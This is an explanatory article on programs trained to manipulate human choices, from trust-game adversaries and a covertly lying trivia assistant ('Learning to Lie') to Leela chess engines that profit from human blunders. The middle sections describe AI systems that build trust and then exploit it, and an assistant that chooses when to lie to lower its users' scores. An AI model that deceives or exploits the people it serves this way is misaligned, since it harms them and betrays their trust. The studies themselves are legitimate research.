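| Investment | After tripling | Share returned for equal earnings | Each side earns |
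|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | none | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | one third | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | one half | 30 |

If the investor passes on less than 5, the trustee ends up with less than the investor even if it keeps everything. A fair-minded trustee therefore has a reason to encourage investment, besides the fact that larger investments make both sides richer. The trustee can't return exactly a third, but it can equalise the totals over several rounds. If the investor passes on 10 in each of three rounds, returning 25% twice and 50% once leaves each side with 60 units.

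Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the human model to the choices of 232 people who had played against a trustee that returned random shares. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment. The team then trained two adversaries against the same model. One sought profit, and its score in each round was the amount it kept. The other sought fairness, and it scored nothing until the last round, when it lost a point for every unit of difference between the two sides' total earnings.

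The profit-seeking adversary, tested on 209 people, built trust and then exploited it. It made high repayments early on, including returns of up to 75% to people who had invested very little, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fairness-seeking adversary. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it earned 273 units from these players, out of the 600 it would have earned if everyone had invested everything and got nothing back.

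The fairness-seeking adversary played with 155 people. It also repaid generously at first, but then returned shares that depended on how much each person had invested. Investments rose over the rounds, and the earnings gap was significantly smaller than with either of the other trustees. Both adversaries had learned from the same human model, so one harmed the investor and the other helped only because their scoring rules differed.

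Errors are harder to identify in this game than in the go/no-go task. Investing is a mistake if the trustee is about to stop repaying and a good decision if the trustee is fair, but the two kinds of trustee look much the same in the early rounds. The profit-seeking adversary gained partly by deceiving people about its intentions, which would also work on a careful reasoner. People also kept investing after repayments had fallen, which looks more like a cognitive limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may have continued out of optimism or a tolerance for risk.

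### Why people were harder to steer than the model

In the two-button task, the adversary's advantage over chance fell by about a quarter, from 26.4 points in simulation to 20 with people. If players varied as much as they did with RaCaS, the margin of error for a sample of 157 would be a little under 3 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop. Both adversaries in the trust game also did slightly worse with people than with the model.

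Dezfouli and colleagues offer one explanation, that the people used for fitting and the people used for testing came from different pools. They also raise a deeper problem. The human model learned from ordinary play, but a trained adversary creates situations that ordinary play rarely produces. The model has few or no examples of how people behave in those situations, so its predictions may be poor. The adversary's own actions cause this distribution shift, and the team kept the networks small partly to limit its effect.

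Training makes the problem worse because the adversary searches for the sequences that score highest against the model. Some sequences score well because people are vulnerable to them, and others because the model mispredicts what people do. The search favours both equally, but only the first kind works on real people.

The test on Q-learning players helps narrow down the cause. In that test, the adversary lost only 0.4 points when it moved from the fitted network to the real algorithm, even though it had also pushed this opponent into unusual situations. A small network can apparently capture a simple, consistent learner well enough for its predictions to hold in new conditions. The network fitted to people missed something, which could be a difference between the two groups or a habit that appears only under pressure from an adversary. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

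Dezfouli and colleagues propose repeating the cycle as a remedy. An experimenter would run the adversary on people, add the new records to the old ones, refit the human model and retrain the adversary. They conjecture that this will often converge on the desired behaviour, but they did not try it.

### Better records, or no simulator at all

Later researchers changed almost every part of this method. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) kept the three steps but gave the program a cooperative aim. Four players draw on a common pool of 200 units. In each round, a planner divides resources from the pool among them, and each player decides how much to give back. Each unit given back adds 2.4 units to the pool, up to its limit of 200. The group therefore does well if players keep giving, but any one player gains in the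 short run by keeping everything.

The team fitted recurrent networks to several hundred games to simulate human players, then trained a planner on the simulated players to maximise the group's total takings. They then tested it on 40 groups of real people. Takings were about 150% greater than under the best of three fixed rules, a proportional rule that based each player's share on what that player had last put back. Like the proportional rule, the planner cut off players who failed to contribute, but it soon let them back in. About 65% of its games lasted all 40 rounds with at least one player still active, and in over half of those games all four players were still active. Under the proportional rule, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but none had all four players still active at the end.

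In this study, the simulated players closely matched the real ones on total takings, inequality, the number of active players and how long the pool lasted. One reason is probably that Koster and colleagues collected games under many different allocation rules, so their networks had examples of how people respond to generous, harsh and mixed treatment, whereas the two-button network had learned mostly from random schedules. The planner's aim may also have helped, since a program that keeps an economy stable is less likely to steer towards strange situations. Koster and colleagues later refitted and retrained the planner on all the data they had gathered, much as Dezfouli's team had suggested, and tested it on people again.

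In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained a program without a simulated person, directly on records of pairs of people playing a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking video game. Their training method lowers the estimated value of actions that seldom appear in the records, which makes the program less likely to rely on guesses about unfamiliar situations.

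The records covered only 20 to 25 long games per experiment and contained no examples of some of the program's tactics. In one version of the task, soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. The program learned to leave a plate on the counter near its partner, who then dropped an onion and served the soup. Nobody in the records had done this on purpose, but some players had put a plate down by mistake and others had picked up one that was nearby. The program combined these two behaviours. In another version, it blocked the way to the onions until its partner went for the more valuable tomatoes.

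To check that the gain came from influence, Hong and colleagues paired the programs with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. With that partner, the influencing program did no better than the alternatives. The human test involved only ten people, so it is weak evidence about how many people would respond this way. Dropping the simulator also makes it harder to work out why a tactic succeeds, as Dezfouli's team had pointed out, because there is no human model to probe.

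### How good the human model has to be

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) compared two models of human behaviour in the same attack. Teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant that, unknown to them, was trying to lower their score. After discussing each question, the students divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant, and the team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. The assistant was honest and 75% accurate for the first ten questions, then chose when to lie during the other 15.

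Lying lowered students' trust in the assistant, because they saw the correct answer after each round. The assistant therefore had to predict how trust would change. One version used a formula from psychology, in which average trust is (1 + wₛnₛ) / (2 + wₛnₛ + w_f n_f), where nₛ and n_f count the assistant's right and wrong answers, and wₛ and w_f are how strongly each kind affects trust. With both weights at 1, an assistant that had been right eight times and wrong twice would have a trust level of 0.75, and one more error would lower it to 0.69. The other version used a small neural network that took the last five rounds as input. When either assistant lied, it backed the wrong answer given by the team member who had been most accurate so far.

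The neural-network version significantly reduced scores in its 13 teams (p < 0.01). The formula's effect on 12 teams was smaller and could have been chance (p = 0.12), and the difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05). This fits the two-button finding that success depends on the human model, but the two assistants differed in more than their human models. The formula-based assistant planned to the end of the game and had an extra penalty built into its score, while the other planned five rounds ahead. The abstract of a later version of *Learning to Lie* also describes a smaller gap between the models, with the psychological one not too far behind in predicting how people rate their teammates.

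The students came to distrust the assistant, but only after it had caused harm. Musaffar and colleagues note that their method relies on quick, clear feedback about who was right, which trivia provides and most real decisions do not. They suspect that the harm could be greater without such feedback. That is plausible because victims would take longer to notice, but the attacker would also lose the information it uses to predict their trust.

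A fitted human model isn't always necessary, since Shani-Narkiss and colleagues matched the trained adversary's score with hand-written rules. The two results come from separate experiments, so a difference of a few points in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Still, the automatic method's main advantage in the two-button task seems to be that it requires no insight into people, rather than that it scores higher than well-designed rules. It does require hundreds of records of people doing the same task.

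Few researchers have tested such methods on people. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They used automatic filters before reading any papers, so they may have missed some, but even several times that number would be a tiny share. They tested their own attack, which times an AI system's errors to coincide with high trust, only on simulated people. It worked best when the errors were well placed rather than frequent.

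### Steerable in one task, stubborn in another

Zhang and colleagues applied the original method to language models instead of people. They had four models, all now outdated, play the two-button task and the trust game. They then fitted a recurrent network to each model's choices and trained a separate adversary for each model. The two-button columns show the share of choices that went to the target before and after the adversary took control of the rewards. The last column describes the profit-seeking trustee in the trust game.

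| Player | Target choices before | Target choices with adversary | Profit-seeking trustee's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from Dezfouli and colleagues) | about 50% | 70% | earned 273 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% | earned 377 |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% | earned less than the investor |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% | earned 205, against the investor's 224 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% | earned less than the investor |

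The three models that the adversary steered almost completely in the two-button task seldom changed buttons, even after several failures in a row. Once they had settled on the target, the adversary could use up the other button's rewards with little risk that the models would collect them. People and GPT-3.5 kept checking the other button, which made them harder to steer.

In the trust game, the order was reversed. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that the adversary had to make consistently high repayments to keep them investing, and it ended up with less than they did. GPT-3.5, the hardest of the four to steer with buttons, continued to invest after poor repayments and lost the most, so the same persistence could protect a player in one task and make it easy to exploit in the other. Each adversary had learned from its own opponent's behaviour in that task, so a badly matched model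 of human behaviour does not explain the reversal.

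## Chess without a piece: building an engine that profits from human error

Dezfouli's team used a few hundred records to learn how people choose between two buttons. Chess players have left records of billions of games, and a chess engine (a program that calculates moves) can now beat any human. Since 2023, volunteers have combined these records with chess engines to build versions that start without a knight, a rook or even the queen, and win by steering people into positions where they are likely to make mistakes.

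### Records, ratings, clocks and an answer key

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, explain why chess suits the study of human decisions. Machines have clearly outplayed people since 2005. Websites record every position, every move and the time each player took, and people played more than a billion games online in 2019. Players range from beginners to the world champion, and each has a rating of playing strength that rises with wins and falls with losses. A 200-point lead gives the higher-rated player an expected score of about 76%, and a 400-point lead about 91%. On Lichess, a free chess site, the average rating is 1525, and a tenth of players are above 2000.

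Engines can also be used to judge human moves, but only imperfectly. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, point out that an engine may prefer one move to another even when both lead to the same result, so a player who disagrees with the engine has not necessarily made an error. They instead used tablebases, which list the result of perfect play for every position with up to six pieces. Programmers compute these by working backwards from positions where the game is over. Tablebases make it possible to define a blunder exactly, as a move that worsens the player's result under perfect play by both sides, for example by turning a win into a draw.

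### What makes a blunder likely

Anderson and colleagues took about 200 million amateur games from an internet chess server and about a million games by the world's strongest tournament players. They extracted every position with six pieces or fewer in which the player could still blunder, which gave them 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 by top players. Many of the amateur games allowed three minutes a side, and they concentrated on these. They then compared the player's skill, the time left and the difficulty of the position as possible causes of error.

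Their simplest measure of difficulty is the share of legal moves that are blunders, which they call the blunder potential, β. Someone who moved at random would blunder at exactly that rate. Real players do much better, and a simple formula roughly fits their record. Suppose that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. Then:

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1) × β)

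The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. The formula then gives these rates:

| Legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| half | 6% | 1% |
| nine in ten | 38% | 8% |
| all but one of 30 | 66% | 22% |

Difficulty mattered more than the players' ratings. Raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased amateurs' errors more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when nine in ten possible moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when three in ten were. The time left had little effect on the blunder rate unless a player was down to about ten seconds.

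The team also trained a program to predict blunders, using equal numbers of blunders and sound moves so that guessing would score 50%. Blunder potential alone gave 73% accuracy, and adding other measures of difficulty raised this to 75%. The players' ratings alone gave 55% and the time left 53%, and neither improved the prediction once the program had the measures of difficulty. In a separate quiz, 720 people were shown pairs of positions and tried to pick the one where the player had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program.

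Skill still matters despite these figures. When the team compared players in exactly the same position, rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. The earlier figures also depend on the data, which ranged from positions with a single possible mistake to positions with a single correct move. Still, the result is useful for profiting from errors, because a player can influence which positions an opponent faces but not the opponent's rating.

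Anderson and colleagues left open whether strong players deliberately give their opponents harder problems. They describe a choice between two moves that a tablebase rates as equal because both lead to a draw with perfect play. One of them gives the opponent a harder problem and will win more games. They also found a few common positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

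### Maia: predicting the move a person will play

Blunder potential indicates how dangerous a position is, but not which mistake a person will make. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia to predict the move a person will play. Its neural network is based on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, but was trained to identify the move a person had actually played rather than the best move.

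The team sorted Lichess games into nine groups by the players' ratings, from the 1100s to the 1900s, and trained a separate version of Maia on 12 million games from each. The network takes in the position and the last six moves by each side, then gives every possible move a probability. Maia doesn't look ahead. Adding even a small search of future moves made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, probably because searching favours moves that work over ones that look natural.

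The table shows how often each program predicted the exact move played, for the rating group it predicted best. Stockfish is a leading conventional engine, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

| Program | Highest accuracy | Rating group |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, looking 5 half-moves ahead | 35.4% | 1900s |
| Stockfish, looking 15 half-moves ahead | 41.1% | 1900s |
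| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900s |
| Maia trained on the 1100s | 50.8% | 1200s |
| Maia trained on the 1500s | 52.2% | 1700s |
| Maia trained on the 1900s | 52.9% | 1900s |

Chess sites often create easier opponents by limiting how far Stockfish looks ahead, but this does not make it play more like a human. The deeper version in the table predicted even weak players' moves better than the shallower one. Each Maia model was most accurate for players close to the level it had learned from. The nine models still often agreed, and even those for the 1100s and the 1900s chose the same move in 65% of positions.

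Maia can also predict errors. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, it predicts the exact mistake in more than a quarter of terrible blunders, such as giving away a queen. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network for the simpler task of predicting whether a player is about to blunder. They used Stockfish to identify blunders, defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the ratings, the clocks and Stockfish's evaluation raised this to 71.7%. As in the tablebase study, most of the useful information came from the position.

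Maia has since become more flexible. Maia Chess, the project's website, describes a network that can imitate any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600.

### Models of individual players

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, adapted Maia to 400 individual players by continuing its training on each player's games. The personal models predicted those players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best standard Maia. The method needs a lot of data. Accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.0% for players with 40,000 games, and from 53.2% to 55.0% for those with 5,000. With only 1,000 games, the personal model did worse than the standard one.

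Players' mistakes were highly individual. Given 100 games by one of the 400 players, the team identified the player 98.3% of the time by checking which player's model best predicted the moves. Using only the player's blunders, they were right 98.9% of the time. A simpler program that used only how much each move worsened the player's position was right at most 1.4% of the time. Players therefore differ more in which mistakes they make than in how bad those mistakes are. Opening habits explain part of the result, since accuracy fell to 55% when the team left out about the first 15 moves by each side.

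An opponent with such a model could in principle set traps for a particular person. But the method has worked less well for grandmasters (holders of the highest chess title). The team suspects that the strongest players choose near-perfect moves so often that ordinary engines already predict them well.

### Why a strong engine plays badly a piece down

A side that starts without a knight almost certainly loses against perfect play, and a side that starts without a queen has no chance. Anderson and colleagues excluded lost positions from their study because no move there can make the result worse, so none counts as a blunder. Similarly, a standard engine assumes the opponent will find the best reply, so it rates every move in a lost position as losing, and its evaluation doesn't favor the confusing ones.

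Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the Leela odds bots on his home computers. In the forum discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Kaufman (2025) explains that when the engine searches deeper, it rates every move as hopeless and picks whichever would last longest against an engine like Stockfish. That is often a poor choice against a person, who may win a slow, simple game easily but go wrong in a complicated one.

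A worked example shows what the engine misses. Suppose that it is a knight down and has two moves to choose from. The sound move loses slowly. A human opponent will usually win by exchanging pieces, but will spoil the game in one case out of ten, so the move is worth 0.10 points on average (with 1 for a win). The risky move gives up a pawn to attack the king. A single reply defeats the attack and wins for the human. After any other reply, the engine scores 0.8 points on average. If r is the probability that the human finds the right reply, the risky move is worth 0.8 × (1 − r). It is the better choice when:

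0.8 × (1 − r) > 0.10, or r < 0.875

The engine should therefore take the risk unless the human would find the reply more than 87.5% of the time. A standard engine in effect sets r to 1 and the chance of a human mistake in the slow game to 0, so it values both moves at 0.

The blunder formula gives a rough idea of r. If the human has 30 legal moves and only one is right, an amateur would find it about 34% of the time and a top player about 78%. The risky move is then worth 0.53 points against the amateur and 0.18 against the top player, better than the sound move in both cases. But if the sound move were worth 0.30, the risky move would be better only when r was below 62.5%, which would rule it out against the top player. These figures are only illustrations, because the formula comes from positions with few pieces and doesn't account for how obvious the right move is.

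Builders of odds engines therefore need a way to estimate how a person will reply. The Leela volunteers have tried three methods, and each brings the engine closer to the calculation above.

### Contempt: assuming a weaker opponent

Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss for each position, based on games between players of equal strength. In 2023, the project added a setting called contempt, which adjusts these estimates for a difference in the players' ratings (Leela Chess Zero, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, 2023).

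The adjustment matters because a weaker opponent has more chances to go wrong in some positions than in others. The invented figures below show how this can change which move the engine chooses. The score counts a win as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Move | Equal players: win / draw / loss | Score | Much weaker opponent: win / draw / loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange queens | 0 / 8 / 92% | 0.04 | 2 / 20 / 78% | 0.12 |
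| Keep queens on | 1 / 4 / 95% | 0.03 | 18 / 12 / 70% | 0.24 |

With contempt turned on, the engine keeps the queens on the board because the position stays complicated and the weaker player has longer to make a mistake. It would otherwise exchange them because that gives it a slightly better chance of a draw.

The volunteers released their first knight-odds bot in November 2023. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) gives its rating settings as 3300 for the engine and 2800 for the human. These settings only roughly describe human players. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) explains that the scale came from games between engines and fitted people poorly below 2800. To simulate a 2700 player against a 2300 player, a user of that version had to enter 2750 and 2550.

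Contempt changed how the engine played. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler studied the knight-odds bot's games and concluded in *GM David Navara* (2024) that finding the best moves mattered much less than keeping up the tension. The bot often gave up more pawns to create chances. It still made some exchanges, trading a piece to remove an active enemy piece and then using its pawns to restrict the opponent's remaining pieces.

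Contempt changes the estimated result of a position, but the search still finds the opponent's best moves. The engine therefore drops an attack that a single reply would defeat, even when a player of the assumed strength would miss that reply. Contempt also worked poorly when several pieces were missing. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the network sometimes played as if its missing bishops were still on the board, because it had learned from ordinary games.

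### Training against imitation humans

In 2024, the volunteers began to train networks specifically for odds chess. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they started from an existing Leela network and continued its training on knight-odds games. In these games, Leela played with contempt and a knight down against an engine that imitated strong human play. The approach resembles the two-button adversary's training, with a model of human play in place of people.

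Kaufman describes the later networks in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a December 2025 discussion that also included Kolby McGowan, one of the trainers. At first, Maia or a similar network played the human side, and some of the volunteers later trained their own networks to do so. Each odds network learned from 100,000 to 500,000 games, whereas starting from scratch would have taken millions.

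McGowan explains that during training, White is always missing a piece and plays to win, while Black always plays like a person. A single network therefore learns both styles, one for each colour. When the engine searches ahead, the network suggests strong moves for its own side and human-looking moves for the opponent, so the search can find moves that people tend to answer badly.

The network's evaluation of positions also changes. notune's *LeelaQueenOdds*, the published description of one queen-odds network, warns that the network rates the starting position without White's queen as completely equal. That would be absurd in ordinary chess, but it is a reasonable estimate if the network's human-like opponents lost about half of their games from there.

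The new networks made contempt unnecessary. According to Leela Chess Zero, they also needed to examine fewer positions to find reasonable moves, and they played much better with several pieces missing.

As in the two-button task, the network can learn to exploit flaws in the imitation as well as real human errors. notune used the human-like network Maia 1900 to produce the training games and another, Maia 2200, to test the result. This helps, but the two imitations may share some flaws. Games against people are a better test, and the volunteers had many of them because the bots play on a public website.

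Some of what these networks learned is good general technique. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman points out that a side with less material should usually avoid even exchanges against any opponent, since trailing 9 to 8 is better than trailing 5 to 4. But he also reports that the odds bots do far better than any normal engine when giving odds to programs trained on human games, which suggests that they have learned more than general technique.

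### Search-contempt: keeping the imagined opponent fallible

Even with a specially trained network, the engine got worse if it searched too long. Leela builds a tree of possible continuations, one position (or node) at a time. At each step, it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average result found so far after that move. U is a bonus that is larger for moves to which the network assigns a higher probability, and it shrinks as the search visits them more often. Because Leela applies the same rule to both sides, a longer search spends a growing share of its visits on the opponent's best replies, including ones a person would probably miss.

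The operators dealt with this by stopping the search early. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) gives the best limits as roughly 800 nodes per move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. The limits kept the engine's simulated opponent weak but also prevented the engine from planning its own moves deeply.

Joshi's solution was to treat the two sides differently. On the engine's own moves, the search works as before. On the opponent's moves, it works as before only until it has made a fixed number of visits, called N_scl. From then on, it stops improving the opponent's choices and picks replies at random, in the proportions it had reached at that point. The probability of reply a is:

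(visits to a among the first N_scl) / N_scl

Suppose that N_scl is 40 and the engine is evaluating the risky move from the earlier example. In the first 40 visits, the search tries the one correct reply 10 times and other replies 30 times. It then fixes r at 10/40, or 25%, for the rest of the search and values the risky move at 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. An ordinary search would soon find that the correct reply is best for the human. If 98% of its visits ended up going to that reply, it would value the risky move at only 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, far below the 0.10 for the sound move.

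The smaller N_scl is, the more the modeled opponent overlooks. With no limit, the method becomes Leela's ordinary search. For the queen-odds engine, notune recommends an N_scl of 40 and a total search of 15,000 nodes when it plays White, and 32 and 12,000 nodes when it plays Black. Kaufman (2025), in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots*, explains that restricting the opponent's side lets the engine look further into its own possibilities.

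Joshi compared the two kinds of search in queen-odds games against one fixed opponent:

| Nodes per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Ordinary search improved up to 800 nodes and then got worse, while search-contempt kept improving. The two also differed at the same number of nodes, so the gain did not come only from extra computing. Joshi doesn't report how many games each percentage is based on, but the gap at 20,000 nodes is too large to be luck unless there were very few games. Against people online, he estimates the gain at about 150 rating points, enough to raise an even score to about 70%, while notune estimates it at 200.

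The method assumes that a person will overlook the same replies as the network does after a brief search, which isn't always true. In one of Joshi's test games of ordinary chess, with N_scl set to 5, the engine made a losing pawn advance because the network initially evaluated the resulting position as level. A person might have seen the problem at once. Odds networks reduce this risk because they have learned which replies people tend to choose, but a low limit can still cause blunders.

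McGowan says in the discussion of the million games that the volunteers have since changed the method to prevent most of these. The newer version divides its visits between ordinary search and the fixed proportions, and relies more on the fixed proportions as the search continues. He says that if the engine searches long enough, it still finds the refutations of its own tricks and abandons them.

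### What information the bots have about their opponent

The bots do not use the opponent's rating. The first knight-odds bot treated everyone as a 2800 player, and Kaufman confirmed in January 2025 that the knight-odds bot still had no information about its opponent. The operators had set it up to play a grandmaster in a game of moderate length, normally the strongest opponent it would meet on Lichess. In a discussion started by Blass (2025), *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way*, another member quotes a comment posted under Kaufman's name saying that the assumed level depends only on which pieces are missing.

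The bots also don't take account of the opponent's clock. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* notes that extra time helps the human much more than the engine. Kaufman says in Blass's discussion that the volunteers could train a separate network for each time limit, but that the benefit would not justify the work. Blass objects that, without separate tests, a change that helps in fast games could hurt in slow ones.

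The operators have sometimes made the adjustment themselves. During a match against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, Kaufman raised the bot's limit from 20,000 to 30,000 nodes because Benjamin had more time than its usual opponents and would see further ahead. He kept the new limit for other games, and the bot's results against people improved, even in fast games. Tests against human-like engines had suggested that 15,000 was best, and Kaufman does not know why people were different. The comparison is informal, but it suggests that these engines differ from real players in some way that affects the best settings.

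The bots also have no information about an opponent's habits. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes their training as based on a model of people in general and suggests adapting them to individuals by analysing past games. Few opponents would have played a bot often enough for this. Of the 100 players on the June 2025 leaderboard reproduced in Blass's discussion, only one had played more than 5,000 games against the queen-odds bot, roughly the number at which personal versions of Maia began to help. Games against other people could supply more data, but personal models have so far helped little with grandmasters, the opponents for whom the knight-odds bot was designed.

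The separate human model, such as Maia, seems to be used only to train and test the bots. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks, but isn't certain, that the engine does not use Maia during a game. McGowan's account supports this, since he mentions running a human-like network inside the search only as a future idea. But the odds network has learned from its training games to predict human replies, and the engine uses those predictions in every search.

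## Chess without a piece: results, and the dispute over what they show

Before 2024, grandmasters who started a knight up usually outscored the best engines. According to Marcogio9, the engine Komodo Dragon had the strongest earlier record in games of 15 minutes a side, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. In 2024, a Leela network trained for odds chess played 18 unofficial games at that speed against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14, drawing 2 and losing 2.

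Leela scored 83% and Komodo Dragon 33%, which corresponds to a difference of about 400 rating points. The comparison is rough because they faced different opponents. But Komodo Dragon was already far stronger than any person at ordinary chess, so most of Leela's improvement probably came from playing odds games differently.

### The matches

Chess players write time limits as two numbers, so 3+2 means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move. Games of about five minutes a side are called blitz, games of about 15 minutes rapid, and games of an hour or more classical. The bots usually reply within seconds whatever the limit, so almost all the benefit of a longer limit goes to the human. In the last row of the table, Leela starts without its queen and the opponent without a knight.

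| Opponent | Date | Handicap | Time limit | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | knight | 3+2 | 1.5 of 6 |
| David Navara | March 2024 | knight | slower | 1.5 of 4 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | 2024 | knight | 15+10 | 15 of 18 |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | knight | 3+2 | 8 of 10 |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | knight | slower | 1.5 of 4 |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | knight | 60+30 | 3.5 of 8 |
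| Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | knight | 3+2 | 14 of 16 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | mid-2025 | rook | 3+2 | 9.5 of 14 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | November 2025 | rook | 90+30 | 22 of 31 |
| Jeffery Xiong | March 2026 | queen for knight | 3+1 | 14 of 34 |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, so their matches give some idea of how much the odds network added. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Navara faced an ordinary Leela network with contempt, the setting that allows for a weaker opponent, while Liang faced the network trained for odds. At 3+2, Leela scored 25% against Navara and 80% against Liang. That is again a difference of about 400 rating points, although it comes from only 16 games.

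Nakamura was ranked second in the world when he lost 14–2 to LeelaKnightOdds (McShane, 2025, *Man and machine*, *The Spectator*). *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) gives a fuller account. Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost 13, ten of them in a row. He had planned to play three games but kept going in the hope of a second win, so a match that long was bound to be lopsided. Still, other players from the world's top 50 had done even worse against the same version of the bot, scoring 4% in 80 games without a win. Kaufman also reports that the bot scored 8.5 out of 9 against Caruana at this speed, and 137.5 to 2.5 against everyone with a Lichess blitz rating between 2600 and 2800.

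After that match, Kaufman thought rook odds would give Nakamura an even contest in blitz. Nakamura then lost the rook-odds match with two wins, five draws and seven losses, even though he had the advantage of moving first in eight of the 14 games. Kaufman notes that the bot was running on faster hardware by then, but expects this made only a modest difference. Nakamura did draw a match with the queen-odds bot in bullet chess, where each side has about a minute.

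Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, was 60 and rated 2473 when he played the first classical match at knight odds. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report, describes how he won the first two games by reaching closed positions, in which locked pawns leave little room for tactics. He drew the next two games, the fourth from a winning position, and lost the fifth after a miscalculation lost him a piece. He then played safely, took draws while ahead, and won the match 4.5–3.5. His approach left him with fewer difficult decisions, which is a sensible defence against an opponent that benefits from them.

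The best-controlled test took place at a chess club in Jerusalem in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 38 games against 19 people, who generally played on real boards, competed for prize money and could not consult an engine. Leela started 31 of the games without a rook. It won 18 of these, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents whose ratings from FIDE, the international chess federation, averaged 2166. That gives a performance rating of 2321, the rating of a player who would be expected to get the same score against the same opponents.

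With only 31 games, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2220 to 2460, allowing only for luck. Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings do, so 2321 may understate the bot's performance. The bot also won both games it played a knight down, one of them against the highest-rated player present. Five games it played two knights down ended level.

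The players who won at rook odds mostly did so by simplifying into winning endgames. All of the winners had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's scale, while some players lost with 90 to 92%. Leela Chess Zero concludes that winning with an extra rook takes near-perfect play. This overstates the finding, because Lichess calculates accuracy from how much each move lowers a player's estimated chance of winning. Someone who stays a rook ahead can make several inexact moves and still have very high accuracy. The losing players' accuracies are more informative, because they indicate that most of these players' moves barely lowered their chances and that a few serious errors decided the game.

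### What thinking time buys

Benjamin was competitive in classical chess against a bot that later beat the world's second-ranked player 14–2 in blitz. The bot improved between January and May, which explains part of the difference. Liang's results are a better comparison because he played one version at several speeds. He scored 2 points out of 10 at 3+2 and 2.5 out of 4 in the slower games, though four games is a very small sample.

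The Leela Chess Zero project tried to measure the effect of thinking time at rook odds. Its bot played 59 blitz games, mostly at 3+2, against grandmasters from the world's top 50. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909, compared with 2321 in Jerusalem. The gap is about 600 points, while the usual estimate of the difference in quality between blitz and classical play is about 500. The project suggests that thinking time is more valuable in odds chess.

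The evidence for this extra 100 points is weak. Against the titled players in Jerusalem, Leela's performance rating was 2417, which would make the gap about 490 points, no wider than usual. The titled players may be the better comparison, because the bot often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes well for the human, and weaker players tend to accept it. Those draws lower the bot's performance against weaker players. The two groups also differed by more than 500 rating points, so part of the gap could come from comparing ratings across such different levels. It is safer to conclude that thinking time is worth several hundred points in odds chess, as in ordinary chess.

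One extra second per move can matter. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore the queen-for-knight bot over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, at three minutes a side or an equivalent limit. Kaufman then allowed three minutes plus one second per move (3+1). Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, so the change gave a winner over a minute of extra time. The bot's performance rating was more than 100 points lower at 3+1, although the players had also gained experience by then.

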